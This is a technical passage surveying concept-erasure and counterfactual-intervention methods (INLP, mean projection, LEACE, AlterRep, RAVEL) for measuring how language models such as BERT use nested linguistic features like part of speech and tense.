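Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) come close to the idea in *CausaLM*. They train BERT further to remove one concept from its representations while preserving another, which they call a control concept. One of their tests uses short template sentences about a person's mood. Swapping names and pronouns in these sentences changed a mood classifier's output probabilities by 0.086 on average, which measures how much the classifier really depended on gender. Erasing gender while preserving race gave an estimate of 0.125. INLP, which takes no steps to preserve other concepts, gave 0.313, and Feder and colleagues suggest that the loss of control concepts may be the reason. Their erased and control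 concepts are related, but neither contains the other. Applying the method to a full set of fine tags would mean erasing the tags while preserving the coarse categories they determine, which is impossible if the erasure is complete. Restoring the broad feature, here the coarse tag, after erasure avoids this contradiction.

The closest test on nested features is in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021). A nonlinear probe needed three directions to tell kinds of verb apart and four to tell kinds of noun apart. Hernandez and Andreas deleted each set of directions from BERT's last layer and had BERT fill a gap in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the verb must agree with "author", not "senators".

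Deleting the verb directions made BERT worse at choosing the right form of the verb, but only slightly worse at predicting that the word would be a verb. The total probability it assigned to verbs in that position fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Deleting the noun directions also had little effect on the broad category, lowering the probability of a noun in the subject's place from 0.85 to 0.82.

This supports ablation because it shows that an experimenter can damage a narrow feature in a real network without destroying the broad one. But if the subdivisions had been completely erased, no linear classifier could have detected the broad categories, so the most likely explanation for their survival is that the erasure was incomplete. The method deletes one small set of directions that is sufficient for the probe, and doesn't search for others that carry the same information. INLP does search for them,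 but when Hernandez and Andreas repeated the experiment with INLP, the effect was less controlled. An experimenter who chooses the gentler method protects "verb" but may leave some of "past-tense" in place, which could make the importance score too low.

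## Least-damage erasure: how much measured importance disappears

INLP, the eraser used in the original BERT experiments, deletes up to several hundred directions to remove one property. A defender of ablation can therefore blame INLP for the inflated scores. Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes precise erasure, but INLP is far from precise. Mean projection, spectral attribute removal (SAL) and LEACE, all published since 2022, need far fewer directions. When these erasers replace INLP in the BERT experiments, most of the measured importance disappears. With nested features, though, even the least damaging eraser possible leaves some inflation, and we can calculate how much.

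### Mean projection and SAL

In each round, INLP trains a probe and deletes its direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* why it needs so many rounds. The usual probe is trained to find the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends mainly on the words nearest the gap. Deleting that direction closes the gap but can leave most of the words in the two classes separated, so the next round finds another direction.

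Their alternative, mean projection, uses every word. It averages the vectors in each class and applies INLP's projection just once, along the direction that runs between the averages:

$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

The two class means are then equal, which is all that linear guardedness requires. Erasing a feature with k labels means removing k − 1 directions.

A single mean projection did as much to remove gender from word vectors as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP did better on a few measures, such as how well the edited vectors matched human judgements of word similarity. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following mean projection with random projections, which suggests that INLP's later rounds delete more or less arbitrary directions. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, since a few extreme words can pull a class average away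 from most of the class.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, build a similar eraser, SAL, using a different method. SAL computes the covariance between each number in the representation and each label, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions along which the representations vary most with the labels, and SAL deletes them. If it deletes every direction that varies with the labels at all, the feature is linearly guarded. A yes-or-no feature has only one such direction, and *LEACE* shows that SAL and mean projection are the same method in that case.

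### How LEACE finds the smallest edit

Many linear erasers guard a feature. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, and its derivation takes only a few steps.

Let $Z$ be the feature to erase, equal to 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the share of inputs that have it. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a follow-up from the research group behind the method, shows that the covariances between $Z$ and the numbers in $x$ form a vector $c$ that points along the difference of the class means:

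$$c = \mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

A linear eraser's matrix $P$ must send the difference of the class means to zero. This is therefore equivalent to removing every covariance with $Z$, or $Pc = 0$.

This constraint says which direction must vanish, but not how much to subtract from each representation. Mean projection subtracts however much of $x$ lies along $c$. Other features may also lie partly along $c$, and then they affect the amount. LEACE avoids this in three steps:

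1. **Whitening.** Subtract the mean $\mu$ of all representations, then stretch and squeeze the space until every direction has the same variance and no two directions at right angles are correlated. The matrix that does this is $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $x$.
2. **Projection.** Whitening has turned $c$ into $Wc$. Delete that direction at right angles, as mean projection would. In the whitened space, whatever lies at right angles to $Wc$ has no covariance with $Z$, so it can stay.
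3. **Unwhitening.** Undo the stretching and add the mean back.

For a yes-or-no feature, the steps combine into one formula:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c$$

The numerator is the best linear prediction of $Z$ from $x$, minus its average. In effect, LEACE estimates how strongly the feature is present in an input and subtracts a proportional multiple of $c$.

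*LEACE* illustrates the gain with a representation made of two numbers, where the first is unrelated to $Z$ and the second is the first plus $Z$. An orthogonal eraser sets the second number to zero. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, which is the best guess of the second number without $Z$. This halves the average squared change from 2 to 1.

"Smallest" here means the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited representations. The proof covers every way of weighting the directions in that distance, including a weighting that counts one direction and ignores the others. So no linear eraser that guards $Z$ can change the broad score less than LEACE does, even though LEACE is computed without any information about which score matters.

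### What remains in the worked example

In the worked example, $x = B\,u + N\,v$, the task depends only on "verb" ($B$), so the true importance of "past-tense verb" ($N$) is zero. Mean projection and LEACE both subtract multiples of $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$. Mean projection subtracts $\tfrac{1}{13}(6B + 9N)$ times this vector, so it alters "sings" because "sings" is a verb, even though it isn't in the past tense. The $v$ coordinate of $x$ is exactly $N$, so LEACE can subtract $N - \tfrac{1}{4}$ times the vector, which depends only on tense.

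| | Before | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad score of "song" | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Broad score of "sings" | 1 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Broad score of "sang" | 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Disturbance of the broad score | – | 40% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |

The disturbance is the variance of the change in the broad score, divided by the variance of the original score. Switching from mean projection to LEACE lowers the disturbance from 40% to 33% and halves the importance score of tense, from 25 points to 12.5. The importance score halves only because mean projection as published doesn't put the overall average back, so the broad score of "sang" falls below the threshold of 0.5. If we restore the average, mean projection also gives 87.5%, which is an importance score of 12.5 points.

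The remaining 33% is the squared correlation between $B$ and $N$, and no eraser that removes all linear information about $N$ can do better. To see why, let $s$ be the broad score before erasure and $d$ the amount that erasure takes away from it. What is left, $s - d$, must have zero covariance with $N$, so $d$ has to carry all the covariance that $s$ had:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d, N) = \mathrm{Cov}(s, N)$$

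A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. It follows that

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,N)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s)\,\mathrm{Var}(N)} = \rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $N$. In the example, the covariance is $\tfrac{1}{8}$ and the variances are $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and $\tfrac{3}{16}$, which gives $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

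This argument doesn't require the eraser to be linear. It applies to the eraser by Holstege and colleagues that protects a chosen label, and to Oracle LEACE, a version of LEACE that looks up the true label of every input instead of estimating it. Oracle LEACE always reaches the floor. Ordinary LEACE reaches it when the representation reveals the feature exactly, as here, and otherwise causes somewhat more disturbance. For instance, if a linear prediction explains 80% of the variance in the feature, the disturbance is $\rho^2 / 0.8$. EleutherAI warns that because Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the true label, it can leave traces that make the feature easier for a nonlinear network to extract.

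The floor is an average over all words, so it can be low even when the damage to some words is large. If only one verb in ten were in the past tense, $\rho^2$ would be about 5%. There would be fewer past-tense verbs, but each one's broad score would still move to the overall average. An importance score computed over all text would show little damage, while one computed only on past-tense verbs would show as much as before.

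### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Later layers can rebuild what an edit removed, so *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which edits every layer. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited representations through the second layer, fits and applies a new eraser there, and continues to the last. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network would not work, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. INLP is too destructive to use this way, since deleting dozens of directions at every layer makes a language model output gibberish.

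Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, observed this rebuilding when they erased the speaker's gender from two speech recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Early layers recovered it almost entirely from each erased input, and only the last two could not recover it at all. Erasing it at every layer barely affected Wav2Vec2, whose word error rate rose from 23.96% to 24.18% on one collection of recordings and from 2.76% to 2.77% on another. HuBERT's error rate rose more, from 19.23% to 21.57% and from 2.07% to 2.90%. A speaker's gender has little to do with which words they say, so the floor on the damage should be close to zero here, and the measured damage was also close to zero for at least Wav2Vec2.

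The results differ for part of speech, which *LEACE* reports scrubbing from seven language models in two families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. The paper measures the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. The last column below gives the share of the increase under SAL that disappears when LEACE is used instead.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Share that disappears |
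|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 59% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 55% |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 47% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 28% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 43% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 17% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 37% |

Both erasers remove all linear information about part of speech, so the gap between them can't reflect how much the models use it. *LEACE* attributes the gap to collateral damage and concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

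The same worry applies to the LEACE column. A predictor that ignores context and uses only word frequencies would need 2.90 bits on the LLaMA text and 2.66 on the Pythia text. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE. Losing part-of-speech information can hardly explain why a model would do worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of the increase must have another cause. One contributor may be that the experimenters blended in some SAL at certain layers to stop LEACE from making the vectors grow without limit.

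Part of speech is also among the broadest grammatical features. *LEACE* ends by calling for experiments on concepts "much narrower than part-of-speech", and for tests of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### The BERT experiment again

*LEACE* also reports a version of amnesic probing on BERT, editing one layer at a time to remove information about 18 coarse part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and did the most harm at layer 11. The choice of eraser therefore changed both how much the model appeared to use part of speech and where it appeared to use it.

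Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. They repeated *Amnesic Probing*'s experiment with visible words using INLP, mean projection and LEACE, for the three properties whose data they could obtain. INLP deleted 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine tags and 240 for coarse tags. The other two deleted one direction per label. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

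| | Dependency labels (41) | Fine tags (45) | Coarse tags (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random directions, as many as INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random directions, as many as mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random directions, as many as LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

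The importance score for dependency labels is 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. In the same order, the scores are 80, 29 and 23 for fine tags, and 21, 7 and 4 for coarse tags. Between 71% and 91% of the importance measured with INLP disappears with LEACE. Dependency labels score higher than fine tags with INLP, but less than a third as high with LEACE.

LEACE also makes the random controls useful. With INLP, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the supposedly relevant ones for two of the three properties. With LEACE, random deletion lowers the score by less than half a point, so the number of deleted directions can't explain the remaining scores. The pattern was the same when BERT had to predict hidden words, which it does with 56.98% accuracy before any deletion. LEACE left accuracy at 48.20% for dependency labels, 37.60% for fine tags and 50.44%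 for coarse tags, while random deletion left it above 56% each time.

Incomplete erasure is unlikely to explain much of why LEACE does less damage than INLP. For coarse tags, LEACE did far less harm to word prediction even though it left a probe with lower accuracy than INLP did (25.87% against 33.91%). The fine-tag results give a little evidence that LEACE removes less of the target. Probe accuracy was 16.28% after LEACE and 10.79% after INLP, compared with 13.22% for always guessing the most common tag. Erasure can be incomplete on new words because they never perfectly match the data used to fit the eraser.

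The remaining damage also falls where we would expect it. LEACE cut BERT's accuracy on determiners, such as "the", by 68 percentage points, but left its accuracy on verbs unchanged and slightly raised its accuracy on nouns. INLP lowered all three. These figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say the runs they did repeat gave similar results.

This strongly supports the reply that crude erasers inflated the measured importance. Most of the importance that amnesic probing found in BERT was an artefact of INLP. The importance that remains doesn't necessarily belong to the erased property, as the results for the fine tags show.

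### Why fine minus coarse is still not the fine tags' own contribution

With LEACE, erasing the fine tags reduces performance by 23.2 points and erasing the coarse tags reduces it by 3.9. The 19.2-point difference can't simply be credited to distinctions such as tense. The earlier objection, that erasing the fine tags does more general damage, is much weaker now that random deletion barely reduces performance. But a model can sometimes recover the coarse tag from fine distinctions that coarse erasure leaves behind.

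For example, suppose a small network represents each word with three numbers, one each for words like "song", "sings" and "sang", and outputs "verb" if the second or third number is above 0.5. Half of all words are like "song", a quarter are like "sings", and a quarter are like "sang". As before, changing "sings" to "sang" doesn't change the output, so tense has no importance of its own.

| Word | Representation | After LEACE erases "verb" | After LEACE erases all three labels |
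|---|---|---|---|
| song | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| sings | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.75, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| sang | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.25, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |

Erasing "verb" succeeds by the linear standard, since the average verb now has the same representation as "song". But "sings" and "sang" lie on opposite sides of that average, and each still has a number above 0.5. The network still gets every answer right, so the coarse score is 0. Erasing all three labels makes every word look the same, so the network never answers "verb" and accuracy falls to 50%. Subtracting the two scores would wrongly credit tense with all 50 points.

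The same error can occur with BERT, because its choice among thousands of words can also use patterns that no single linear classifier detects. The subtraction can also give too low a value. If a model needs both "verb" and "past tense" to find the right word, erasing the coarse tags already makes the model miss that word, and erasing the fine tags does no further damage. The difference would then be zero even though the model depends on tense.

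The control that restores only the coarse tags would give a better estimate. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reached 96.83% when they restored all the fine tags after LEACE. If restoring the coarse tags alone gave nearly the same result, most of the 23 points would be due to the coarse categories.

### Erasing narrower concepts

A few experiments have since used LEACE on more specific targets. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports erasing negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT. As a control, it uses random erasure matched in energy, meaning roughly that both edits remove the same amount of signal, which is stricter than matching the number of directions. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one test from 59% to 45.7%. Across five tasks, the erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that they specifically affected the intended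 concept. However, none of the three concepts is a special case of another, so these checks provide little evidence about nesting.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, erased nested concepts. They trained small models from scratch on two tasks, translating English into Japanese and converting English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

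The full models did badly on these sentences, so Kumon and Yanaka also searched each model for a subnetwork, a subset of its weights that performs better with the rest switched off. In translation, the subnetworks got 91.4% of the indirect-object sentences exactly right, up from 47.0% for the full models, and 57.0% of the subject sentences, up from zero.

The broad concept in their experiment was constituency, meaning which words begin and end a phrase. The narrow concepts were the same boundaries, but only where a prepositional phrase modifies one kind of noun phrase, such as a subject. They scrubbed each concept from every layer and measured accuracy on the new sentences, then did the same with dependency labels.

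Erasing the whole of constituency took the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero. The narrow erasures gave three different results:

- On indirect-object sentences, erasing only the boundaries around modified indirect objects lowered accuracy by much less than erasing all boundaries. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork has some other way of handling these sentences that doesn't depend on their syntax.
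- On subject sentences, erasing only the boundaries around modified subjects did almost as much harm as erasing all of them. They take this as heavy reliance on that specific structure.
- On subject sentences, erasing the boundaries around modified *direct* objects made accuracy considerably better, especially for logical formulas. The subnetwork had apparently learned the direct-object pattern from training too rigidly.

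Kumon and Yanaka used linear probes to confirm that the erased labels were gone. After nearly every erasure, the probe labeled no test sentences entirely correctly, and the highest rate was 9.7%. They also tested whether the models could still translate content words one by one, which requires no syntax. Erasing constituency lowered the score on this test from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full models, and by 4 to 7 points in the subnetworks. Neither check shows whether erasing a narrow concept also damages the broad one. That would require testing, after a narrow erasure, whether the model still represents where phrases in general begin and end.

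Losing the broad concept reduces accuracy to almost nothing, so an erasure that leaves accuracy largely intact, or improves it, can't have destroyed the broad concept throughout the sentence. This suggests that LEACE can remove a narrow concept from a real network without removing the whole broad one, and that the first and third results are fairly reliable.

The second is not. Erasure gives the words at the edges of a modified subject the same average representation as all other words, most of which presumably do not mark a phrase boundary. The edge words should therefore lose part of the broad concept as well. Every test sentence contains a modified subject, so no unaffected sentences dilute the damage. The drop could mean that the subnetwork relies on how subjects in particular take modifiers, or only that it needs information about where phrases begin and end.

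None of these experiments has a known right answer to check against. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) supplies one with artificial medical forum posts, in which a disease determines the symptoms and the symptoms shape the text. The researchers could therefore generate the same post with one symptom changed and measure how a classifier's diagnosis shifted. Importance estimates from LEACE missed these true effects by 0.65 on a scale where 0 is perfect, while the best method, which compares each post with a similar one that differs in the symptom, missed by 0.36. LEACE correctly identified which of two changes mattered more 46% of the time, roughly the same as guessing, against 75% for the best method. It did somewhat better at overall rankings, and for one classifier it found two of the three most important symptoms. Symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together, so erasing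 one should disturb the others, which may account for part of the error.

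## The case against deletion: correlated features and value swaps

LEACE makes the smallest edit that linear erasure allows, but some critics of ablation object to deletion itself. They argue that the deleted directions often encode other features too, because the classifiers used to find them pick up anything correlated with the target. They also point out that deletion can leave a network in a state that no input would produce. For example, the subject of an English sentence is singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a representation without grammatical number. They propose counterfactual replacement instead, such as turning a past-tense verb into a present-tense one.

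### Why an accurate probe can use the wrong features

A probe will use a correlated feature if that makes it more accurate, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it can use one even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. In their proof, some dimensions of a representation encode the target feature and others encode the model's task. The target dimensions are enough to classify every example correctly. But a standard probe is trained to maximize the gap between the classes, so it will also use the task dimensions if they help separate the examples nearest the gap.

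Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for tense and one for sentiment, and a model calls a sentence cheerful when the sentiment number is positive. The four combinations of tense and sentiment are equally common, so a sentence's tense gives no information about whether it is cheerful.

| Sentence | Representation (tense, sentiment) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Past, cheerful | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
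| Past, gloomy | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Present, gloomy | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Present, cheerful | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe can identify every sentence's tense from the first number alone or from the sum of the two numbers. The nearest sentences lie 1 unit from the boundary when the probe uses the first number and 1.41 units away when it uses the sum. The probe with the widest gap therefore weights tense and sentiment equally, so INLP deletes a direction that encodes sentiment as much as tense.

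After the first round of INLP, the new sentiment number is half the difference between the old sentiment and tense numbers, so the model's output now depends on tense, which it didn't before. The new number is zero for half the sentences. For those, the model's output is a guess, and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A new probe can still predict tense with 75% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes everything that is left. The model's accuracy drops to 50%, and tense gets an importance score of 50 points even though the original model never used it.

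Mean projection and LEACE would not damage the other feature here, because the average past-tense sentence, (2, 0), and the average present-tense sentence, (−2, 0), differ only in tense. The proof therefore shows a problem with erasers built on widest-gap probes, not with all erasers. When the features themselves are correlated, as nested features always are, the class averages differ in both features, so mean projection and LEACE damage the other feature too.

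### Erasing a feature that the model ignores

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues needed models known not to use a particular feature. They trained each model only on examples with the same value of that feature, so that the feature could not help with the task. One model classified whether a sentence contradicts another, without using the presence of negation words such as "never". Another detected whether a tweet mentions another user, without using the author's gender, and a third classified the sentiment of tweets, without using the author's race. They also trained a model on artificial text to detect sentences containing number words, without using sentence length.

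They then used INLP to erase the ignored feature from each model. Erasing it should have changed nothing, so any loss of accuracy is an error of the method. They also varied how often the feature's label agreed with the task's label in the data used to train INLP's probes, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

At every level of agreement above 50%, INLP reduced the contradiction model's accuracy to chance and the two Twitter models' accuracy to less than 60%. On the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% whatever the correlation, but it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement, by the time the model's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would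 lead researchers to believe wrongly that these models use the erased features.

The number of rounds alone may explain the damage in the uncorrelated artificial case, since enough rounds of INLP could destroy any representation. Comparing INLP with random removal would reveal this. But it wouldn't explain why the same number of rounds did more damage when the correlation was stronger. The experiments don't include an eraser based on class averages, so they show less about LEACE than about INLP.

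The paper also proposes a way to detect the problem, the spuriousness score. It uses only the examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words, and compares a classifier's accuracy on them with that of a clean classifier, one that doesn't use the unwanted feature:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier}}\,\right|$$

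If the clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and the other gets 60%, the score is 0.25. The score also works for probes. On the artificial task, the score of INLP's probes rose close to 1 in the early rounds, so the probes were relying heavily on the task's features.

Comparing an ordinary probe with a clean one could be a useful check for nested features. Every past-tense verb is a verb, so only verbs in other forms, such as "sings", have the broad feature without the narrow one. A clean probe for tense is trained only on verbs. If an ordinary probe misclassifies "sings" as a past-tense verb much more often than the clean probe does, it has partly learned "verb". The experimenter would also have to test the probes on past-tense verbs, because a probe that never predicts "past-tense" would get every "sings" right.

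### Changing a value with AlterRep

AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, swaps a feature's value using the directions that INLP finds. INLP splits a representation $x$ into the part that lies along those directions and a remainder $x_N$, and keeps only the remainder. AlterRep puts the deleted part back, but pointing towards the value the experimenter chooses:

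$$x^{+} = x_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot x|\; w \qquad\qquad x^{-} = x_N - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot x|\; w$$

The sum runs over INLP's directions $w$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In the earlier example, INLP turned (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which moved the probe's total from 2 to 0. With $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep's $x^-$ is (−0.4, −2.2), with a total of −2, so the word is as far from the probe's boundary as it was originally, but on the other side.

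Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should be "is" to agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the gap as inside the clause, BERT should become more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

Editing BERT's middle layers did push it toward the wrong verb form, whose average probability rose from 8% by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit, which marks the gap more strongly as outside the clause, had little error to correct and lowered it by at most 2 points. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, it lowered the error by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect on sentences where both nouns had the same number, or on sentences without a relative clause.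 Edits along random directions didn't produce this pattern.

This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy. Deletion is usually expected only to make the model worse, which many kinds of damage could do. The swap caused BERT to make the specific mistake that was predicted, in the sentences where it was predicted.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

An edit's completeness and selectivity are hard to check because nobody can directly see what a representation encodes. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both with validation probes, which estimate the probability of each value of a feature before and after the edit. They train these probes separately from the probes that guide the intervention, on different data.

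To compare two sets of probabilities, they use the total variation distance $\delta$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target after the edit. A perfect swap would put all the probability on the new value, which we can write as $P^*$. A perfect deletion would give each of the $k$ possible values the same probability, written $U$. The completeness scores are

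$$C_{\text{swap}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{deletion}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, U)$$

Selectivity compares the probabilities for a feature that the edit was not supposed to change, before ($P_j$) and after ($\hat P_j$):

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_j, P_j)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest possible distance from the starting probabilities, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of $C$ and $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low. For instance, an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is low because it doesn't change the target feature.

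Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT's choice of verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the answer is "locks", not "lock". The target was the number of the subject, "boy". The feature to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys". They compared AlterRep with two deletion methods: INLP and RLACE, which searches for a small set of directions whose removal hurts linear probes as much as possible. They also tested three nonlinear swaps, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which nudge a representation until a nonlinear probe detects the opposite value. For the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

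| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the difference in their results comes from what they do with the probes' directions. The nonlinear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two deletion methods scored lowest in nearly every layer.

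Deletion often does badly in these results because it is incomplete. After INLP, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, when a perfect deletion would have left both at 50%. Deletion did not cause more collateral damage, as INLP and RLACE were slightly more selective than AlterRep and much more selective than the nonlinear swaps.

Part of that failure may come from how it was measured. Validation probes are trained on unedited representations, which all encode grammatical number. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may not have learned to handle representations without it, and they see this as a problem with the whole idea of deletion. The main validation probes were also nonlinear, so they could use information that linear erasers aren't designed to remove. With linear validation probes, deletion looked more complete but less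 selective. The study did not test LEACE.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how selective either kind of edit is when features are nested, meaning one is a special case of the other. Among the test sentences with a noun like "keys", that noun was plural after about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. This correlation is weak, and every combination of singular and plural occurs.

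### Why a swap between siblings spares the broad feature

"Past-tense verb" and "present-tense verb" are siblings, meaning narrow features that belong to the same broad one. "Sang" and "sings" are both verbs, so changing one into the other doesn't require any change to "verb". Deleting "past-tense verb" does, because a linear eraser has to make past-tense verbs indistinguishable on average from all other words, including nouns.

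In the worked example, $u$ is the direction for "verb" and $v$ is the direction for tense, so "sang" is $u + v$ and "sings" is $u$. Swapping past for present removes $v$ and leaves the broad score at 1. The model still outputs "verb", so tense correctly gets an importance score of zero. By contrast, even LEACE halves the broad score.

A value swap spares "verb" only if the experimenter finds the swap's direction by comparing past-tense verbs with other verbs. A swap along the wrong direction can be worse than deletion. Suppose an experimenter uses AlterRep with the direction that separates past-tense verbs from all other words, $\tfrac{2}{3}u + v$. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit subtracts twice as much of this direction as mean projection does. The broad score of "sang" falls from 1 to −0.54, and the model classifies the word as a non-verb with high confidence.

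The relative-clause experiment contains a real case of this. Ravfogel and colleagues found separate directions for five kinds of English relative clause. "Inside an object relative clause" is a narrow feature, and "inside a relative clause" is the broad one. But they compared words inside one kind of clause with words outside relative clauses, not with words inside another kind. The edits learned from one kind also changed BERT's behaviour on the others, though less strongly. Ravfogel and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that BERT has a general notion of a relative clause, but it would be an unwanted side effect for someone trying to measure the importance of object relative clauses alone.

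### Interchange interventions and RAVEL

AlterRep computes the new value from a probe's directions. An interchange intervention copies it from another input. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the part of the base representation that carries the feature with the same part of the source representation. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the feature's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new representation is

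$$x' = x_{\text{base}} - W^\top W\, x_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\, x_{\text{source}}$$

A value swap inserts a value that the network computes for some input, although the combination of that value with the rest of the base representation may be new.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this operation into a benchmark with two tests. Suppose they want to test a supposed continent feature in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". When they make the same edit with the prompt "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". The Cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended, the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, and the overall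 score is the average of the two.

One of the methods they tested, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions by training interchange interventions to succeed on the Cause test. Swapping values along the directions it found for a city's continent also changed the model's answer about the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues then trained the directions on both tests at once, which greatly reduced such side effects. This version scored highest overall, with 60.1% on cities and other items it had not seen in training and 65.6% on new prompts. Replacing the whole representation scored about 40%.

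Swapping one attribute's value can still change others. Even the improved method couldn't change a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how Llama 2 stores the attributes.

RAVEL also contains a nested pair, because a city's country determines its continent. Under the two tests, copying the country from Tokyo to Paris should produce a city in both Japan and Europe. No such city exists, yet a network that changed the continent to Asia to match the new country would lose points. Swapping between siblings avoids this problem. With Rome as the source, the country changes from France to Italy, and the continent should stay the same. For nested features, then, the source needs to share the broad feature with the base, but the benchmark doesn't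 require this.

### What a swap does not measure

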